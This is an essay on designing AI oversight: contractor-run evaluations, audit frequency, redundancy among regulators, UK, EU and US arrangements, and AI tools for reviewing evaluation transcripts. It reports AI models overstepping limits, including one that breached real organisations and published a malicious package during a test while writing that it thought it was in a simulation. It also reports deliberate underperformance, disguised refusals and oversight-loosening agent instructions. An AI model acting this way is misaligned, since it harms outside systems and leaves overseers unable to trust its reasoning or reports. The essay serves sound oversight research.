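Contractors can also cause incidents. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some dating back to April. The tests involved Irregular, a private company that runs security evaluations for AI developers. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

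AISI had a similar accident that month, but using a contractor means another organisation has to get the settings right. The developer may assume the contractor has blocked internet access, while the contractor may assume the developer is monitoring the model.

A contract for dangerous tests should name the person who checks the network before each run, the person who watches the run and everyone who can stop it. The duty to report breaches should bind the contractor as well as the developer, since the contractor may otherwise tell only its client.

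California's registry probably wouldn't have covered these tests, because AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a test of a model's hacking ability usually isn't such an audit. A government that wants safe contractors needs to license dangerous testing, whether or not the tester calls it an audit.

The harm also spread to other testing. In August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations, so an overseer that relied on them would have temporarily lost some of its information. A public agency should keep enough testers of its own to cover the most important risks if a contractor has to stop.

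### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for AI regulation. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. This usually works well, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

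Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

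Investigators from the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegation programme. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency.

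Independent AI auditors would be in a better position than Boeing's employees, who depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. But their independence wouldn't help an agency that could no longer understand their reports. An official who has never tested a model may accept a weak method because it appears in a long report signed by a respected firm.

The agency should repeat some of its auditors' work. Suppose auditors spend 100 person-weeks on each of five developers, and the agency repeats a fifth of that work. This would take 100 person-weeks, or two and a half people working 40 weeks a year. In practice the agency would need more people, because the repeated work has to cover biology, cybersecurity and other specialist fields. If it can't afford to hire them, it has probably delegated too much.

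Auditors should send serious findings directly to the agency, and developers should have to report any major change to a system the auditors have already approved. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf and strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose safety-critical information.

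### Yearly audits and weekly changes

An AI model can change much faster than an aircraft. Suppose an auditor had started work on GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, in June 2026 and reported three months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, so the report would have covered the previous model. By December, AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Smaller changes matter too. Brundage and colleagues cite a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for which model each user gets. If a company makes one such change a week, an audit of a single set-up covers one of about 52 set-ups used that year.

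Yearly audits are still useful for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or how the company handles complaints from staff. Much of the Illinois audit covers such things. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic audits for them, add a review after each major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for the model's everyday behaviour.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies Ashby's law of requisite variety to yearly audits. An auditor acts only once per visit, while a group of AI agents keeps producing new behaviour. Janssen rightly presents this as an application of the law and not a proof, since a yearly audit may also lead to permanent controls that operate every day.

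To check continuously, an auditor first needs a way to tell which model is running. The auditor could send the same questions to the audited model and the public product and look for statistical differences between the answers. The auditor and the developer also have to agree in advance on which changes are large enough to require a new review, and there is no consensus on that yet. After such a change, the audit's conclusion should lapse until somebody has checked it again.

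The logs must also contain enough information to answer the auditor's questions. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. A log that lists only these actions can't show whether the messages contained secrets from the documents. It also has to record what kind of information each agent handled and where the content of the messages came from. Janssen planned to test this by giving three groups of experts different kinds of log, but his July report had no results.

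If a developer makes 50 small changes a week and the monitoring software wrongly flags 4% of them, someone will have to investigate about 100 false alarms a year. At two working days each, that would take one specialist about 40 weeks, not counting time spent on real problems. Making the software less sensitive would save time but miss more dangerous changes, so the auditor should choose the setting and report it to the regulator, and the developer shouldn't be able to change it alone.

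## Dividing oversight among several bodies

A public agency can check some of an auditor's work, and a second agency can check the first. Most frontier models already have several overseers. Institutional density refers to how many separate bodies oversee the same systems and how closely they work together.

The simplest reason to divide oversight among several bodies is that they have different specialist knowledge. A medicines agency knows which advice from a chatbot would harm a patient, a cybersecurity agency knows which attack would shut down a hospital, and neither could learn the other's job quickly.

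A second body may also notice what the first has missed. In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau used engineering reasoning to defend overlap between government agencies, which most administrators saw as waste. If a car has two brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit makes it one in a thousand. This works only if the circuits fail independently, since two circuits that share a leaking tank of brake fluid are not much safer than one.

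After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, other countries' regulators acted as a check on the FAA, which had certified the plane. China grounded it within about a day and the EU a day later, while the FAA at first maintained that it was safe and was among the last to act. But before the crashes, the other regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so the design had received little review beyond the FAA's.

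Several bodies are also harder to silence than one. When CAISSI stopped publishing in August 2026, AISI kept publishing, although the White House's hold on new models soon showed that the US government could weaken AISI too.

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued more broadly for having several decision-making bodies, because they can try different rules, learn from one another and use local knowledge. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied police forces in dozens of American metropolitan areas. Small and medium-sized forces generally served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones did, but a few big providers were enough for specialised services such as crime laboratories. For AI, this might mean having many bodies that monitor how hospitals or banks use a model, and a few that can test whether a model helps people make weapons. The comparison is limited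 because a bad police force mainly harms its own town, while people everywhere may use a model that one lax country allowed.

### Three bodies that each catch 60%

Suppose three bodies each catch 60% of a model's serious flaws, and their methods are independent. Each misses 40%, so all three miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, and together they catch 93.6%.

Now suppose the three bodies use similar tests, which leave 30% of the flaws invisible to all of them. Each body still catches 60% of all flaws, so in every hundred it finds 60 of the 70 visible ones, or six in seven. Together, the three bodies miss only 1 in 343 of the visible flaws, but they also miss all 30 of the invisible ones.

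| Arrangement | Serious flaws caught |
|---|---|
| One body | 60% |
| Two bodies, independent methods | 84% |
| Three bodies, independent methods | 93.6% |
| Three bodies, shared blind spot | 69.8% |
| Ten bodies, shared blind spot | 70% |

Two bodies that work differently therefore provide better oversight than ten that work alike. A government with money for another evaluator should first ask what the new one would do differently, then how many it needs.

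Two bodies can't discover a blind spot they share by comparing their findings. If there are 100 flaws, 30 of which neither body can detect, and each body independently finds 60 of the other 70, their lists will share 51.4 flaws on average. The usual way to estimate a total from two overlapping lists is to multiply their lengths and divide by the overlap. This gives 70, so the bodies would conclude that they had found nearly all the flaws.

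More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent bodies wrongly objects to 5% of safe models. If any one of them can hold up a release, together they will hold up 14% of safe models. Requiring two to agree cuts this to under 1%, but they then stop only 65% of the flaws, hardly more than a single body would. Larry Heimann drew the same distinction between false alarms and missed flaws in a 1993 study of NASA and the Challenger disaster. A reasonable compromise is to let any one body demand more testing, which delays a company by some weeks, and to require wider agreement before a withdrawal.

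Bodies that share oversight also have to spend time keeping in touch. Among n bodies there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which means 3 pairs for three bodies and 351 for twenty-seven, the number of countries in the EU. If each pair held a one-hour call every month with one official on each side, the calls would take 6 working hours a month for three bodies and 702 for twenty-seven, about the time of four or five full-time staff. A central office that spoke to each of the twenty-seven would need only 27 calls a month, but everyone would then have to wait for it.

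### Should there be one strong regulator?

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In September 2026, Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that nobody coordinates these regulators, and that people harmed by AI fall into the gaps between their responsibilities.

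The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent statutory oversight body that would take concerns from the public, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish offenders (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The body could also take systems off the market (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026). High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and the law would ban very powerful systems that risk widespread serious harm, including by escaping human control.

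The committee's best argument is that British law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, and no regulator can test a system before release or block it. The thirteen existing bodies lack that power even collectively, and adding a fourteenth for another sector wouldn't supply it.

Opponents of a central AI regulator mostly object to the loss of specialist knowledge. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI, and could impose one set of rules on both. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection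 law, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Current law may be enough for privacy, but that doesn't help with a model that can break into company networks.

A House of Commons committee has proposed dividing the work by function instead of by sector. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. For frontier models, this seems better than dividing oversight by sector, because one body could stop a release without needing expertise in hospitals and law firms, and AISI wouldn't have to enforce rules against companies whose cooperation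 it needs.

A government could still underfund a single regulator or fill it with friends of the industry. The regulator would also have to be good at catching serious flaws. If it caught 75% of them, it would catch more than the three bodies with a shared blind spot, but no more than two bodies with independent methods.

In its reply to the Joint Committee, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Any of these would also cost money. Regulators had warned the committee at a hearing in February that legal powers alone would not be enough.

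### How the EU divides the work

The EU divides AI oversight between a central regulator and national ones. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Omnibus, gave more of the work to the central regulator. Mondaq describes the division.

| What a company offers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built on a model by the same company or group | AI Office |
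| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system built on another company's model | National authority for the system, AI Office for the model |

For the systems it oversees alone, the office can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there.

The last row will probably cause the most trouble. Suppose a Dutch firm builds a purchasing agent on an American company's model, and the agent sends a client's money to a fraudster. The model may have been too easy to fool, or the firm may have let the agent pay strangers without asking anyone. An investigator would need both companies' logs to determine the cause, but the Dutch authority oversees the firm and the AI Office oversees the model's developer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur this boundary and could delay action. They also note that many agents don't count as high-risk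 systems under the Act, so most of its duties don't apply to them. The national authority might therefore be responsible for the agent but have few rules to enforce.

EU countries had until August 2025 to name their authorities. Soon afterwards, 31 campaign groups complained in an open letter from epicenter.works that almost none had done so. Several have since done so. Italy named two agencies that September and Ireland named 15. Spain had already created a new agency for AI.

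The number of countries with a named authority is a poor measure of capacity. Ireland has 15 bodies, which form 105 pairs that may need to coordinate, and most of the bodies had other work before the Act gave them this. According to the open letter, an authority can't fine anyone without national laws on penalties. A useful count would include only authorities with full-time AI staff and the legal power to impose a penalty. Authorities still have some time to hire, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

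### The international network of institutes

Ten governments and blocs launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not among the founders. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over companies or its own members.

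The members have tested models together. In a pilot for the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In 2025 a larger group tried to get harmful answers out of two models in ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, which an institute testing only in English would have missed. A third exercise, on agents, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The testers learned to read each step an agent took, since an agent could attempt something dangerous and still produce a harmless final result.

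These findings are mostly about testing methods, so they don't show that the network has made any particular model safer. The language exercise is still a good example of useful density, because each country contributed something its partners lacked.

Agreement on methods also has a drawback, because shared tools such as AISI's Inspect make the institutes' results less independent. 10 Downing Street said in late November 2026 that the British government would open AISI's expertise to other countries, and that AISI would publish new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. A common list of tests would be riskier than common standards for reporting results, which would help everyone.

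The network is less effective at passing on news of accidents. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sharing risk information across borders was one of the clearest gaps. The assessment would not capture private channels between governments, but Australia's experience with the Medicare breach suggests that warnings don't always arrive.

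Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the network grow into an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had approved their domestic rules. He thought this was practical because many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Such an agency could close gaps that a voluntary network can't, but Belfield expected it to take years or decades, and it would need the US government's support.

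### State laws beside a weak federal centre

In the United States, most of the legal duties on frontier AI developers come from state law, but the testers work for the federal government. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois added compulsory audits.

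Federal and state oversight could complement each other. If CAISSI found that a developer had broken a promise in its safety framework, California could take the developer to court. But CAISSI would have to tell California, which is less likely while the White House opposes state regulation.

The states' laws also overlap. California requires developers to report critical incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York requires a report to its financial regulator within 72 hours. A developer may have to report the same incident twice, on different deadlines, and officials in each state then have to find an engineer to explain the report. The extra paperwork is a small burden for a company worth billions, but the duplication takes up scarce time in both state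 governments.

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An effort to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

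Supporters of a federal override are right that fifty sets of state rules would be wasteful. But if Congress removed the state duties without creating federal ones, CAISI would have to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. California's law offers a sensible alternative by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Congress could end the duplication by writing a rule strong enough to qualify.

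### How divided oversight fails

When several bodies oversee the same company, each may work less hard because it trusts the others. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned in 2004 that extra security forces at nuclear sites could reduce security in this way. In the example above, if each of the three independent bodies caught only 26% of flaws instead of 60%, together they would catch about 60%, no more than one body that took full responsibility.

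Oversight can also have gaps when every body does its own job properly. *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, by Judge and Elahi, describes a lightning strike that cut power to over a million British customers in August 2019. The electricity network responded as designed and restored supply in about 45 minutes. But the disturbance had shut down 60 commuter trains, half of which could not restart until a technician arrived, and railway companies cancelled 371 services. An AI failure could similarly spread from one body's remit into another's, for example if a bank's AI agent misused a hospital's data.

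Companies may look for the mildest overseer. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its bank's regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American agency that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. A 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi gives better evidence that overseers differ. It compared federal and state examiners who inspected the same banks in turn, and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often. In the EU, an AI developer might get a similar choice by selling its agent through an unrelated partner, which would move oversight of the agent from the AI Office to a national authority.

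Dividing the work also spreads specialists thinly. If 27 authorities each hired one biologist, and vacancies and training left each post productive 70% of the time, every authority would lack a biologist for more than three months a year. A shared team of nine biologists would almost always have at least one working, though authorities would sometimes have to wait for help.

| Failure | An early sign |
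|---|---|
| A gap between bodies | Two of them refer the same complaint to each other |
| Duplicate demands | A company gets several requests for the same documents in different formats |
| A search for the mildest overseer | Companies restructure soon after one body becomes stricter |
| Experts spread too thin | Neighbouring agencies advertise for the same few people |
| A common blind spot | A serious incident is of a kind that no body had tested for |

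### Ways of coordinating that have worked elsewhere

One way to avoid duplicate demands is to appoint a lead authority. Under the EU's data protection law, a multinational company deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, and other countries' regulators can object to that regulator's decisions. In 2021 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other regulators objected, and the final fine was €225 million. This shows that other regulators can correct a lenient lead authority. But the case took almost three years, and an AI developer might release several new models in that time. A lead authority for AI would need deadlines of weeks, and any other body would need the power to act alone in an emergency.

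In Britain, the competition, data protection, financial and communications regulators work together through a looser arrangement, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Society for Computers & Law reports that when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, all four issued statements, and the competition regulator said Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers. The competition regulator might have secured that change alone, but the four at least avoided giving Meta contradictory instructions.

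Aviation again has the best model for reporting incidents. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. It has received over two million reports. People use the system partly because NASA can't punish them. An AI database could work the same way for near misses, while breaches that harm outsiders would still go to a regulator. Every overseer in the network should be able to search the database, or another government will learn of an incident too late, as Canberra did.

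There is less evidence for staff exchanges. The European Central Bank supervises large banks through teams that combine its own staff with national officials, who can explain local practice to one another. It is hard to separate the effect of the mixed teams from that of the bank's stronger powers. However, exchanges would take little staff time from AI institutes. If each of the network's ten founding members lent one tester for four weeks a year, they would give up 40 person-weeks in total, about one person's working year.

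Mutual recognition of tests has saved the most money. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety tests if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections. The OECD estimates that this saves governments and industry over €300 million a year. Countries accept the data but can draw their own conclusions, so one can ban a chemical that another allows.

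AI institutes could accept each other's results when one of them has run a test well, provided the model version and safeguards match. They should not accept every result, because then each model would get only one check. An institute that accepted a partner's cyber results could use the weeks it saved to build a test that no other institute has.

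## Using AI to test models and read the results

Sharing tests saves weeks, but each institute still has to read what its own tests produce. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation runs can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. That is about three and a half years of work, at 40 weeks a year. Some of those tokens are text that the model processed more than once, but even if only a tenth were new, reading the new text from one task would take 500 hours.

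People who investigate real incidents can also have too much to read. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face, using AI to help them read the agents' message board. To read all 70,000 messages and files themselves in eight-hour days, each investigator would have had to get through about eight a minute.

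In AI-assisted supervision, an oversight body uses AI tools to test systems, read records or sort cases. A tool that reads transcripts lets the agency examine many more of them, but nobody will look at most of what it clears.

### What the tools do

A model can turn one tester's idea into hundreds of test cases, for example by translating it or changing one condition at a time. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used a small model to remove every rule about format, length and wording from users' requests, so that they could test what a checker misses when it doesn't know the rules. But a thousand variants of one idea may all test the same weakness, so an agency should count the ideas rather than the test cases. It should also have people check a sample of the cases for mistakes.

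A model can also play a customer, a fraud victim or the defender that AISI's cyber ranges lacked. These simulated actors can make mistakes that an agency would blame on the agent being tested if it looked only at the scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found such mistakes in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The paper concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the agents' reliability, measured as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five of five attempts, by nearly 50%.

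A fixed rule can grade a hidden string of characters, but for essays and refusals testers increasingly use another model.

Models can also search transcripts for conduct that nobody thought to score. AISI and a private group, Meridian Labs, developed Inspect Scout for this, and the research organisation Transluce offers a similar tool, Docent. Mohl and colleagues describe an AISI review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer. This would have looked like a lack of ability from the scores alone.

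An overseer can have an AI agent set up and rerun a developer's own evaluation, while people check that the model version, token budget and safeguards match. But if the original scorer was faulty, a rerun that uses it will repeat the error. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. A developer can make its claims easier to check by releasing the transcript, as Anthropic did for the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic also tested an edited version of the transcript that made it clearer the target was real, and reported that the model still took offensive actions. An outside body with access to Mythos 5 could test its own edits.

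### Judging the whole run

Many tests of agents still check only the final result. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the τ-Bench analysis, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

Kirgis and colleagues describe three ways a final score can mislead. First, it may misstate an agent's ability because of a shortcut or a broken tool. Second, a score that measures ability accurately may still be a poor guide to real use. In one study they cite, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the solutions that had passed a coding test. Third, the score may hide harm. An agent that fails a coding task because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the project.

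The purpose of a search also determines how much evidence it needs. An agency that wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases, which people can check by hand. It should therefore set the tool to flag too much, since a false alarm takes some time to read but a missed deletion may be far more serious. An agency that wants to publish a rate, such as "the agent breaks its instructions in 4% of runs", has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases.

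### How closely the tools agree with people

Agreement is very good for some tasks and poor for others. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of real cases a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect tool.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide whose contributors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, reports one of the best results. To measure how often agents refused cybersecurity tasks, the researchers tried searching for words such as "sorry". This missed many refusals, so they had a model read the whole transcript. On 400 samples, the model reached an F1 of 0.998 against a researcher's labels. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one person did the labelling.

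Mohl and colleagues gave two models the harder task of finding four flaws that can make a test of agents misleading. They built scanners for these flaws in Inspect Scout and compared the models' flags with human grades.

| Flaw in the test | Real cases GPT-5.4 found | Real cases Claude Sonnet 4.6 found | Found by at least one | Better model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 0.50 |
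| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 0.37 |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 0.74 |
| Tools were broken | 74% | 17% | 78% | 0.27 |

The scanners did worst on broken tools, probably because they lacked information about what the test's designers intended. One test leaves software uninstalled so that the agent has to install it, and the scanners often flagged this as a fault. Real agreement may be lower than the table shows, because the human graders could see the scanners' output before they decided. The samples were also small, so GPT-5.4's true rate for broken tools could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

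Even a scanner with decent scores produces mostly false alarms when problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts show an agent that could see the answer. Two scanners together find 75% of these cases (see the table) and wrongly flag 20% of the clean transcripts, a rate Mohl and colleagues also measured. People then have to read 75 real cases and 1,980 false alarms. That is much less reading than all 10,000 transcripts, but only one flag in 27 is real, and the scanners miss 25 cases.

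What a tool is told to look for can matter as much as the model it uses. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested security scanners on "skills", files of instructions that people add to AI agents. Some of these instructions loosen human oversight, for example by telling the agent not to ask for permission. The scanners mostly looked for malicious skills. The best of them scored an F1 of 0.36 at detecting loosened oversight, and about a quarter of the scanners' flags fell on instructions that made oversight stricter. When the researchers gave the model inside the scanners their own definition of loosened oversight, it scored 0.65.

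### What an AI judge must be shown

An AI judge is a model that reviews another system's output. Kumar and colleagues varied what the judge could see while keeping its model and instructions the same. A "blind" judge saw the output, sometimes with the question. An "informed" judge also saw the material that the output was supposed to be consistent with, such as a source article or a set of rules. They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on seven public datasets that already had correct labels.

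On 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents, judges that weren't shown the documents scored between 56.5% and 58.7%, where 50% is chance. When they were given the documents, the same judges scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. Using the most expensive judge made almost no difference, because even a skilled judge can't notice that a claim contradicts a document it hasn't seen.

More material was not always better. On news summaries, a correct summary written by a person did harm:

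| What the judge saw besides the summary under review | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% |
| A correct summary by a person | 55.2% |
| The article | 76.9% |
| The article and the person's summary | 61.8% |

The judge apparently treated anything missing from the person's summary as an error, although two good summaries can include different facts. A reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer.

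The judge also kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it was given only the 11% of the source nearest to the claims under review, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

The most worrying result is that a system's responses got worse when it acted on a blind judge's complaints. The responses met 84% of the rules in their instructions before revision, but only 70% after one round of the judge's feedback. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%. A regulator that ordered changes based on a blind review could therefore make a product worse.

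Kumar and colleagues present the study as an application of Ashby's theory, in which the blind judge is the thermostat that senses only the result. The theory did not predict the numbers well, as 32 of the 81 advance predictions they tested met the bar they had set. They work for Hosho, a company, and nobody outside it could verify when the predictions were made. They also tested written answers instead of long agent transcripts, so the percentages may not apply to those transcripts.

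Still, the main finding plausibly applies to transcripts too. A scanner that looks for broken rules should have the agent's instructions, its permissions and what its tools returned. Picking out the relevant 11% will be harder, because an agency searching for unexpected conduct doesn't know in advance which passages matter.

### Checking the checker

An agency should measure a tool's errors on its own transcripts before relying on it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

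1. Experts label a sample of transcripts without seeing the tool's answers. If the question is subjective, several experts label each one.
2. The agency scores the tool against these labels, separately for each kind of problem.
3. Testers plant known problems in other transcripts and count how many the tool finds.
4. The tool reads the full set. People check what it flags and re-read a random share of what it clears.
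5. The agency repeats the exercise when either the tool's model or the model under test changes.

The first step can take a lot of work when problems are rare. Mohl and colleagues estimate that people need about 100 confirmed cases to get a usable measure of how many a tool finds. If one transcript in ten has a problem, they must screen about 1,000 to find that many. This is a good reason to plant cases, but planted problems may be more obvious than natural ones. Mohl and colleagues used planted cases to develop their scanners and left them out of the final scores.

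Changes to either the tool's model or the models being tested can affect the results. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole set-up again when the tool's model changes, because another model may apply the same instructions differently. They also found that different generations of tested models worded their refusals differently, so a tool that recognises refusals from older models might miss those from newer ones.

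If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read, labelling 400 and re-reading 300 takes about 233 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person. Doing this for 20 releases a year would take over 130 person-weeks, but the illustrative team of eight has only 80 to spare. The team could save time by reusing old labels when only the tool changes, and by doing the full exercise only for models that differ a lot from earlier ones.

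### What 300 clean transcripts prove

Suppose people re-read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the tool had cleared and find no problems. If a share *p* of all the cleared transcripts were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. A set of 100,000 cleared transcripts could still include about 1,000 bad ones.

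| Cleared transcripts re-read, with no problem found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Possible misses in 100,000 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 hours |

The bound holds only if the readers catch every problem in the transcripts they read. If they catch only 80% of problems, the cautious figure Mohl and colleagues used in their own planning, the bound for 300 transcripts rises to 1.25%, or 1,250 possible misses. If the readers overlook nothing and find one problem, the bound is about 1.6%, and they should work out why the tool missed it.

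The miss rate here is the share of cleared transcripts that are bad, which is different from the share of bad transcripts that the tool missed. If the tool flags 200 bad transcripts but clears 1,000 other bad ones, it has found only one in six. The planted cases in step 3 are meant to detect a tool this weak.

People should also re-read cleared transcripts that look odd, such as those that show a success after unusually few steps or a run that stopped just short of its limit. These are more likely to contain problems, but they don't count towards the 300, because the calculation works only for a random sample.

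A total of 1,000 possible misses may be acceptable for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but not for an agent that might attack a hospital's network. No practical amount of re-reading will bring the number low enough for such an agent. The agency would do better to block the agent's access to outside networks during the test, so that an attack the tool overlooks can't reach anyone.

### How AI checkers fail

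Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders can favor longer answers, and sometimes their own answers or those of similar models. The size of the bias varies, so they advise measuring it on the agency's own data. An agency could have experts grade answers from several companies' models, then check whether the AI grader gives its own and similar models higher scores than the experts do.

Using a grader from another company avoids only part of the problem. If both models learned the same false claim about a laboratory procedure, the grader will approve the other model's mistake. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program or an answer key, instead of another AI judge, to decide whether a revised answer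 was better. Agencies should do the same wherever answers can be checked against a fixed rule.

Relying on a tool from the company under test is also risky. The company could change the tool without notice, and it might learn from the agency's requests what the agency was looking for. It could also withdraw the tool in a dispute. AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, so this is a real possibility. An agency should keep at least one open-weight model on its own machines that can do the essential work, even if a closed model does it better. A very small model is enough for some jobs. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, a small program that only checks whether one statement follows from another found as many errors as a large model did in answers based on a source, but it failed on summaries that paraphrased their source.

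Local tools also keep secrets inside the agency. A transcript from a pre-release test may contain a developer's trade secrets or dangerous instructions, and sending it to another company's model could expose them. Alternatively, the checker can run where the data is already held. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an AI reviewer that would screen a company's code and research records and show human inspectors only possible breaches of an agreement. The inspectors would still have to verify that every required review took place and that nobody had manipulated the reviewer.

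The last weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it believes. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read it for signs of what the model intends. This has exposed models that considered giving wrong answers on purpose. But Anthropic reported that, while uploading the malicious package, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. The evidence it had showed that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that.

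*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for contradictions between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The scanner can catch some of these contradictions, but it does not show what happens inside the model, and it would miss false reasoning that is consistent with the answer.

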